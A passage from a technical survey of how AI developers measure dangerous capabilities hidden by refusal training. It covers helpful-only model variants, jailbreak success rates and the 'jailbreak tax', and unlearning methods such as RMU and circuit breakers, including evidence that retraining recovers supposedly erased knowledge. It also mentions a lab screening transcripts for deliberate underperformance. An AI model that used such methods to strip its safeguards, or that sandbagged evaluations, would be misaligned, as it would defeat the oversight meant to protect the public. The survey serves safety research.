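How a developer should respond to such scores depends on how much dangerous knowledge is too much. Bowen and colleagues considered two possible limits. If the limit is 60%, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe behind OpenAI's own interface. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored about 55% and 45%, might even be safe as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, all four models are acceptable, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are mainly a reason to worry about its successors.

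Bowen and colleagues could not get helpful-only versions of those four models. They made versions of five open-weight Llama 3 models that refused much less often, and tested each model before and after the change. In each table cell, the first figure is for Meta's released model and the second is for the altered version.

| Model | Multiple-choice chemistry score | Refusals on 39 dangerous chemistry requests | Correct answers to those requests |
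|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22%, 23% | 74%, 8% | 15%, 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28%, 29% | 84%, 3% | 18%, 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54%, 52% | 80%, 8% | 18%, 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64%, 64% | 46%, 8% | 15%, 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66%, 66% | 64%, 21% | 15%, 23% |

The multiple-choice scores changed by at most two points, even where refusals fell by more than 70 points. Scores on a general test of common sense also changed by at most two points. This result is expected if refusal training changes whether a model answers but not what it knows.

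The last column is harder to explain, because the share of correct answers rose for only one of the five models. If refusals were all that prevented a useful answer, it should have risen sharply once the models began to comply. Part of the problem is the automated grader, which credited the released Llama 3.2 3B with correct answers to 18% of the requests, even though the model had refused 84% of them and so could have answered at most 16%. There were also only 39 requests, so a score of 15% means six correct answers. Bowen and colleagues trusted the multiple-choice scores more.

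Even so, the best of these models picked the right option 66% of the time but correctly answered no more than 23% of the dangerous open-ended requests. Those requests were a small, unusually dangerous subset, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But recognising a correct answer among four is easier than producing one, which is what an attacker needs the model to do.

### The safety gap

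Some of the same researchers, who work at the non-profit FAR.AI, then measured how the difference between released and altered models changes with size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defined a model's "effective dangerous capability" as its accuracy on WMDP multiplied by its compliance rate on dangerous requests. This is a practical version of the two-factor formula from the first section. The safety gap is the difference between the altered and released versions:

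safety gap = (a₁ × c₁) − (a₀ × c₀)

where a is accuracy, c is the compliance rate, 1 marks the altered version and 0 the released one. If the change leaves accuracy at the same value a, the gap simplifies to a × (c₁ − c₀). It then grows in proportion to what the model knows, as long as the two compliance rates stay the same.

To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and kept the 1,111 that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. They measured accuracy with the standard version of WMDP, in which a model cannot refuse. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

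Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and was much the same with and without refusals. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Llama 3.3 70B complied far more often than the others even as released.

As a rough illustration, suppose every model's compliance rate rose from 5% to 95%. The gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 for the largest. These figures understate how much the gap grows with model size because they include lucky guesses. The correction from the first section lowers the two models' accuracies to about 40% and 80%, so the gap doubles from 0.36 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest. Even 40% may be too high for the smallest model, because test-taking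 tricks work on many of these biology questions and the same model did no better than guessing on chemistry in the table above.

Effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for most of the released models, whatever their size. A developer who tested only released models would have seen almost no increase in it between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues cautioned that two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and that they had not tested models with safeguards designed to survive further training.

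Altered models can lose some quality that WMDP does not detect. On 100 harmless trivia questions, some altered Llama versions gave answers that another model rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's. The loss was smaller in larger models, and other altered versions showed almost none.

Multiplying two averages is also an approximation, because accuracy and compliance are measured on different questions. In an invented example, half of all dangerous requests are mild and half are severe, and a model complies with 8% of the mild ones and none of the severe ones. If it complied with every request, it would get 80% of the mild ones and 40% of the severe ones right. The averages are 4% compliance and 60% accuracy, for a product of 2.4%. But the true rate of useful harmful answers is 3.2%, because the model answers only mild requests and gets 80% of those right. Dombrowski and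 colleagues pointed out that the product can also overstate the danger, if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP.

### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model trained to refuse harmful requests. Anyone could retrain it, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

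Wallace and colleagues first made a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

They compared the results with three open-weight models already available to download, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the released version. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

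One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero on it because it refused, while the specially trained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The trained version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four other tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's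 decision to release it.

The cybersecurity results were different because the released model had never refused those tests. Training improved its results on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. No model could complete the more realistic simulated attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, which removing refusals would not fix.

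The final biology scores are too high to measure what refusal training had hidden, because only some of the improvement came from removing refusals. The rest came from new skill and better use of the browser. The version that only lost its refusals is the better comparison for measuring the hidden capability. The final scores are more useful as a high estimate of what an attacker might achieve, though they are not a strict maximum. Wallace and colleagues noted that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that a better-equipped attacker might get further.

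The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, since the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. They also warned against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually produce a model that crosses the threshold.

### Which versions laboratories test in 2026

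In 2026, the leading laboratories use helpful-only versions of their models for many, but not all, of their dangerous-capability tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four biology tests to the refusal-trained model, then adjusted the scores by using probes to identify refusals and counting each refusal as a correct answer. This gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored if it had answered every question.

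Assuming the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, a middle estimate of its score is s / (1 − r), where s is the original score and r is the share of questions that the adjustment changed from wrong to right. The last column of the table gives this estimate, which is not OpenAI's.

| Biology test | Threshold based on experts | Original score | Refusals counted as correct | Middle estimate |
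|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% |

The adjustment matters most for the test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work themselves. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and 6 wrong, and it refused or only partly answered the other 16. It would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to match the experts' score of 80%. The adjustment moves Astra from well below the experts to well above them. OpenAI said that Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributed large changes in the reported scores mostly to safety training.

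Exam-style questions can therefore stop getting around refusals. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI checkpoint scored 52.0% on SecureBio's virology test, which leaves out overtly hazardous material, and refused none of the questions. Astra, however, refused some of the SecureBio virology questions that OpenAI gave it. As developers train models to refuse a wider range of technical requests, the raw scores of released models become a less useful measure of what they know.

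OpenAI did use a helpful-only version of Astra to test for its higher, "Critical" threshold. One way for a model to reach this level is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's reason was that it had deliberately trained its models to refuse in many of the areas involved. On most of these tests, it published scores for both versions:

| Biological design test | Released model | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
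|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on the protein test, and neither version reached a threshold. Refusals do not seem to have lowered scores much, perhaps because the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous design work. The protein result also suggests that the two versions differ in more than how often they refuse, or that the scores vary by chance.

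Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training, including some with broad safety training, some helpful-only versions and the final release candidate. It also used a Claude model to search a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance, either of which could make a model look less capable than it is.

Anthropic found that, without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests. With safeguards, the two models performed about equally, so testing only with safeguards would not have revealed the increase in capability.

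Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on running an online influence campaign, and reported both results. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused. The lack of ability is more reassuring than the refusal, because it would still hold if somebody got past the refusals. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for this test again with Claude Mythos 5.1.

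MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1 notes that, for known chemical and biological weapons, the company already assumes several Claude models could help people who have basic training. Anthropic's newer tests therefore examine whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons.

Other test settings can change the results. For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the highest reasoning setting, to get an upper limit, and its safety tests at the lowest.

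### What refusals still prevent

Users of a closed model cannot retrain it unless the developer lets them, so for most of them the refusals stay in place. Most of the released Llama models rarely complied in the safety-gap tests, so someone who asks once and gives up will usually get nothing useful. GPT-5.6 Sol was less reliable. When SecureBio tested it after its limited release, it refused only 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, though it answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio reported that the best models, with the help of separate filters, refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

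Persistent users have better odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers allowed ten tries at "prompt injection", which uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time. If those tries were also independent, each had about a 7% chance of success. The success rates that developers reported had been falling. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests of Astra, which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks.

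An answer obtained despite refusal training may also be worse than one from a model that never refused. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the grader used in several of these studies, measured this effect separately from compliance. The researchers applied jailbreaks to 313 forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without refusal training. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from the jailbreaks. The researchers also applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks generally made the answers less accurate, less detailed or less relevant.

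Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They trained Llama 3.1 models to decline all questions about biology or all questions about mathematics, used eight known techniques to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

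tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the answers obtained) / original accuracy

Only actual answers count towards the second accuracy figure, so a technique that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The 70B model originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One technique cut that accuracy by 91% (the tax), so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct. Other techniques caused almost no loss. How often a technique got the model to answer had little to do with how much it reduced accuracy. The tax was not consistently lower for larger models or higher for harder problems.

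Nikolić and colleagues tested refusals trained by a model's own developer by rewording mathematics problems to mention bombs, drugs and similar subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Some jailbreaks then got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy was as much as 26% lower than on problems reworded to mention unicorns and magic potions, so the strange wording alone does not explain the drop.

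Models trained to refuse biology questions could still answer them almost as accurately as before once at least one of the techniques had got past the refusals. This would not have been possible if the training had erased their knowledge. The training also left ability in other subjects intact. A model trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on questions about the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6% before the training.

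A helpful-only version may therefore overstate what a typical attacker gets from a closed model, because it answers without any jailbreak tax. It is a better guide to what an expert attacker or someone who has stolen the weights could get. None of these experiments used expert graders to measure the tax on genuine weapons requests. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to make that possible by giving researchers access to versions without refusals.

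### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argued that companies should publish dangerous-capability results both without safeguards and with them. Results without safeguards indicate how much harm could follow if someone stole the weights or got past the refusals, while results with safeguards indicate what users of the product can get today. Readers need both to work out how much the safeguards contribute. Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons.

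Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that few gave both results. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic published capability results from a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not publish matching results for the released models or say how often the low-refusal version still refused. Google tested only the released version of Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote one sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for weapons-related risks and did not say which version it had tested. In separate cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as having no guardrails, although they still refused some requests. A helpful-only result is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how often that version refuses.

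The 2026 reports described above are a clear improvement, and outside evaluators, who in 2025 mostly saw only released models, have also gained some access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave both the final model and a helpful-only version to SecureBio and to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR also received the model's raw chains of thought. As conditions of its access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication.

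One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument that a model is safe, so refusals hardly matter if the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and capabilities may not matter if it refuses reliably. Bowen and colleagues replied that the second set of results still helps a company plan for its next model and for the possibility that refusals fail.

Critics also point out that capability tests can miss abilities that better prompting or tools would bring out. Bowen and colleagues agreed, and recommended treating the scores as lower limits and leaving a margin for error. They saw the problem as another reason to test without safeguards, since refusals lower the scores further.

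A more practical difficulty is that developers may have to make a model without refusals specially for testing. They often train for helpfulness and safety together, so there may be no earlier version that was fully capable but had not yet learned to refuse. Creating a helpful-only version gives the company another dangerous set of weights to protect from theft. Bowen and colleagues thought strict access controls could manage this risk. They also recommended that companies share detailed results privately with government institutes and tell the public at least whether a model has crossed each capability threshold.

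## Using harmful text to erase knowledge

Refusal training seems to leave most dangerous knowledge in place, so a developer may also try to erase it through unlearning. Existing unlearning methods can lower WMDP scores nearly to chance, but tests suggest that much of the knowledge usually stays in the weights.

### Forget sets and retain sets

The crudest way to make a model unlearn a text is to reverse ordinary training and make the text less probable. The loss then has no lower limit, so training goes on damaging the model. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tried this on a small Llama model with facts about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials. The model forgot all the target facts, but it also failed every related question that it should still have been able to answer. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects,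 fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, no better than guessing.

Most methods therefore train on a retain set as well as a forget set, and minimise a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The constant α sets how much weight the training gives to preserving other abilities.

The contents of both sets matter a great deal. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for hacking-related terms. They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much usable detail it gave an attacker, and kept those that scored 9 or more. They did not train on the WMDP questions, so a lower score on them would mean the model had forgotten more than the exact training text. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

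They also collected harmless biology papers and programming text to use as retain sets, reasoning that a model should be trained to distinguish safe biology from dangerous biology. But their method worked better with Wikipedia text, because the more closely related text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

No forget set contains everything a model has read about a subject. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from the correct answer to each WMDP question appeared in the forget set that Li and colleagues supplied. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Removing only the facts in the forget set would leave many of these questions answerable, so a method has to disrupt the wider subject to get a low score.

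### RMU

Li and colleagues' own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), acts on the model's internal states and ignores the words it writes. It works as follows:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and chooses one of its earlier layers.
2. Software draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training, and multiplies it by a large constant c.
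3. The model reads forget text. Training pushes its internal state at the chosen layer towards c × u for every token.
4. The model reads retain text. Training holds its state at that layer close to the state in the frozen copy.

Written out, with h_new for the state in the model being trained and h_old for the state in the frozen copy, the loss is

L = mean of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × mean of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over retain tokens

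where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. When training covers both biology and cybersecurity, it alternates between them.

The direction of u hardly matters. An earlier version of the method steered states towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that random directions worked equally well, because the effect came from making the state vectors very long. They think later layers have trouble processing such large values.

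The table gives scores before and after RMU, in per cent. Virology and computer security are two of the subjects in MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
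| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. They left its biology score at 44% or higher and lowered its MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points.

RMU has a small effect on the MMLU average but causes a large loss in the subjects closest to the dangerous ones. It reduced Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to guessing on introductory virology, which a nursing student might need. College biology held up better, with Zephyr-7B falling from 68.1% to 63.2%. Losing useful knowledge in this way is unlearning's equivalent of over-refusal, and it may be harder for users to notice, since a refusal makes clear that the model isn't answering.

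A WMDP score of exactly 25% is also the wrong goal. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed at the rest, it would score

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

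The same calculation gives an ideal score of 28.0% for Zephyr-7B and 28.9% for Yi-34B, and RMU brought the models to 28.2% and 29.0%. Despite the close match, the models are unlikely to have kept precisely the harmless part, given their losses in computer security.

RMU can also make a model misbehave on harmless questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set can be enough to cause this. It compares these words to backdoor triggers, which are particular inputs that set off a hidden behaviour.

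RMU was still a standard point of comparison in November 2026. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* gave Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B lower WMDP scores than RMU did and slightly higher MMLU scores, though both models still did worse on MMLU than before unlearning.

### Circuit breaking

RMU's forget set consists of documents about a subject. Circuit breaking applies a similar idea to harmful conversations, and aims to interrupt a model while it is producing a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a language model without safeguards to write short harmful requests and answers across many categories. Their retain set contained ordinary conversations and the harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

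When a model that already refuses harmful requests reads one, its internal states may be the ones that precede a refusal, and scrambling them would damage the refusals. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests that prompted them, and added examples of refusals to the retain set for Llama-3.

Instead of a random target, circuit breaking uses the model's own original state and trains the new state to be at right angles to it. The loss is

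L = c_s × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c_r × ‖h_new − h_old‖

with the left-hand term computed on harmful text and the right-hand term on retain text. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The weights c_s and c_r change during training. At step t of T, c_s is α(1 − t/2T) and c_r is αt/2T, so training starts by concentrating on disruption and ends with equal weight on both terms.

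Real internal states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the harmful-text term works. Suppose the original state on a piece of harmful text is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| New state | Cosine with (3, 4) | Harmful-text term |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | (15 + 0) / 25 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | (−9 − 16) / 25 = −1 | 0 |

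Training turns the harmful-text state away from (3, 4) until the two are at right angles. The "max" keeps this part of the loss at zero past that point, so training doesn't push the state further, which would only do more damage. Halfway through training with α = 10, c_s is 7.5 and c_r is 2.5. If the harmful-text state has reached (5, 0), its cosine similarity with (3, 4) is 0.6. If a state on retain text has drifted from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), it has moved a distance of 0.5. The total loss is then 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75.

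For the same harmful text, with u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 20, RMU's target would be (16, 12), which is four times as long as the original state but points in almost the same direction (the cosine is 0.96). RMU disrupts the state mainly by changing its length, while circuit breaking mainly changes its direction. In practice the two methods overlap somewhat. Zou and colleagues found that the states also grew much longer after circuit breaking, although its loss doesn't require this.

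The training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one processor. Zou and colleagues then tested direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training:

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Average compliance, direct requests and attacks | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Harmless user requests refused | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |
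| MMLU | 59.1% → 58.9% | 65.6% → 65.0% |

Protection was best when the training data covered harms similar to those in the test. Training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, carried over less well than training on a broad one. A developer worried about weapons would therefore want to include technical weapons material in the harmful examples.

All the safety figures in the table are compliance rates, which don't measure whether the models lost any knowledge. Another experiment in the same study suggests that they may not have. Zou and colleagues left the original models unchanged and added a probe that stopped an answer as soon as it detected harmful internal states. Across five of the tests, the probe cut Mistral-7B's average compliance from 80.6% to 14.3%, while circuit breaking cut it to 11.2%. The probe removes no knowledge, yet it gave most of the same protection. Circuit breaking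 may work similarly, by training the weights to detect harmful states and garble the output.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for attacks on its internal states. For each training example, software searches for a small change to those states that makes the unwanted output as likely as possible, and the developer then trains the model to give the wanted output despite the change. Ordinary adversarial training needs written examples of attacks, but this method can imitate the effect of attacks that nobody has written yet. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added it to existing unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. Adding it to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4% and the MMLU score by about one point. Adding it to a method based on reversed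 training lowered the biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%.

### Refusal as the target of forgetting

A model trained with RMU often produces gibberish when asked about the targeted subject. This is unpleasant for users and reveals which subjects the developer tried to remove. Some newer methods train the model to give a sensible reply instead, which makes unlearning similar to refusal training.

Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to answer every question in the forget set with "No idea", repeated until it is as long as the original answer. On the retain set, the model has to reproduce its own earlier predictions. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

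JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to compare base and chat models. Unlike D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit.

The choice of loss affects how strongly training changes the model at the start. Suppose the model gives the target word a probability of q. The total slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores is 2(1 − q) for the usual supervised loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn. A model that can answer a question will rarely output "No idea", so q might be 0.001. The slopes are then about 2.0 and 0.007, a difference of almost 300 times. The retain loss initially has zero slope because the model's predictions have not yet changed. The usual loss therefore makes large, unopposed changes early on, and Singh and colleagues found that the model never fully recovered from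 them. JensUn makes small changes at first, and the forget and retain losses stay in balance.

They tested the methods on 100 questions about the five historical topics. They asked each question in 15 wordings, with and without other answered questions before it, and counted the fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Llama-3.2-3B answered at least one version correctly for 76% of the facts before unlearning, 12% after RMU and none after JensUn. JensUn also lowered the model's accuracy on related questions from 60.1% to 56.0% and its MMLU score from 59.6% to 57.7%.

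A model that learns to say "No idea" might start saying it too often. Of 4,000 answers to related questions that the model should still have answered, 4.2% were refusals or broken text. That rate is modest, but the topics were narrow. In another test, JensUn was less effective with a larger forget set. When the number of famous people to forget rose from 10 to 20, the share of questions about them that the model still answered correctly rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. Virology is a far larger subject than 20 biographies, so it may be harder to erase.

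Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, went further and treated unlearning as the problem of learning where to refuse. Their method has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set teaches the model to refuse questions about, for example, Stephen King. At this point it also refuses similar questions about other people. The researchers then have a language model replace the forbidden name with a permitted one, such as J. K. Rowling, to produce a "boundary set", and use reinforcement learning on both kinds of question. The reward is

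r = α × [refuses] + (1 − α) × [names the forbidden subject], for forget questions

r = β × [does not refuse] + (1 − β) × [resembles the original model's answer], for boundary questions

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The boundary set does the same job as the matched look-alikes that reduce over-refusal in ordinary refusal training. RULE needed only 12% of the forget set, plus boundary questions equal to 8%, and by Zhang and colleagues' measures it forgot more and answered more naturally than the methods they compared it with.

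A model gets RULE's full reward on a forget question by recognising that it is about Stephen King and declining to discuss him, even if it still knows the facts about him. RULE is therefore better described as narrow refusal training, and there is no particular reason to expect its effects to survive a jailbreak better than other refusals do. JensUn has a similar target, so it may also teach refusal rather than erase knowledge, although it has done better in tests of whether the model still knows the facts.

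### Erasing and hiding

A model that fails a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise definition of the difference. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949 and a model learned that instead. Unlearning has erased the fact if the weights afterwards would be the same in both worlds, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, the condition is

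I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, Y for the right answer, and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. If someone with unlimited skill could inspect the weights and do better than a coin toss at guessing the year, the fact was only hidden.

The design of RMU gives some reason to suspect that it hides knowledge rather than erasing it. RMU changes only three layers, so any facts stored in later layers are still there, but those layers receive unusable input. The early layers must also still recognise dangerous biology, because the model scrambles its states on that subject and not on others.

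Li and colleagues had evidence that RMU does remove knowledge. Probes trained on the internal states of RMU models did only slightly better than guessing on WMDP questions. An automated search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps against the unlearned version, though they tried it on just two prompts. Deeb and Roger were not persuaded by the failed probes, because a linear probe detects only what is present in the states at that moment and other researchers had jailbroken RMU models by hand. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general suppress the output while the knowledge remains in the hidden states.

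Deeb and Roger's test checks whether unlearning removed information from a model's weights, without requiring anyone to guess which attack might recover it. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of unconnected historical events, then retrain the model on some of the facts and ask about the rest. Learning the year of one event can't teach the model the year of another, so if its answers to the remaining questions improve, the information must still have been in the weights and unlearning had only hidden it.

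They summarised the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the original model scores 80% on the remaining questions and the unlearned one scores 70%, the recovery rate is 88%. On a test with four options, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, giving a recovery rate of 31% rather than zero.

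Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a version of reversed training with a retain set. They used several collections of facts, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Wherever unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. By this test, all three methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

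Recovering facts through retraining proves that the model still held the information, but failing to recover them doesn't prove they were removed, because the retraining may not have been good enough. Many unlearning studies teach a model invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning and then remove them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that this can make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

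JensUn has passed a similar test on real facts from pretraining. Singh and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on two of the five historical topics and asked about the other three. It answered 5% of those questions correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The original model could correctly answer questions about 76% of the facts across all five topics. This is much stronger evidence of erasure than exists for RMU, but it comes from a small model and a few dozen facts. Dangerous biology is also far more closely connected than these historical topics to knowledge that a model should keep.

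### How long the effect lasts

Whether unlearning survives further training matters most for open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to users, and again after a customer has fine-tuned it. Li and colleagues proposed RMU for that situation, and reported that fine-tuning on the forget set restored the cybersecurity score. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a very small amount of further training restored about 75% of the WMDP score lost to unlearning, or about 60% when the unlearning included latent adversarial training.

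Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed that unlearning is fragile. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite several studies in which a few steps of further training defeated current methods, and report that filtering the pretraining data was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. JensUn is an exception on its own benchmark. After a longer round of unlearning, further training on unrelated text or on the retain set restored only 3% of the historical facts, compared with about half for several other methods.

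More durable methods can also do more damage to general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods on Zephyr-7B after adjusting them to reach almost the same WMDP score. The model trained with a method designed to resist relearning scored 41.4% on MMLU, while the others scored about 54%. The methods differed in several ways, so resistance to relearning may not account for the whole gap. Still, a developer would have to weigh a loss of that size against the protection.

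## Removing harmful text before pretraining

Knowledge is hard to erase once a model has learned it, so a developer may prefer to remove dangerous documents before pretraining. In published experiments, data filtering has lowered models' scores on dangerous subjects with little damage to their other abilities. Its effect has usually lasted longer under further training than that of unlearning or circuit breaking. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, and an attacker who has the missing documents can cheaply train the model on them.

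### Choosing what to remove

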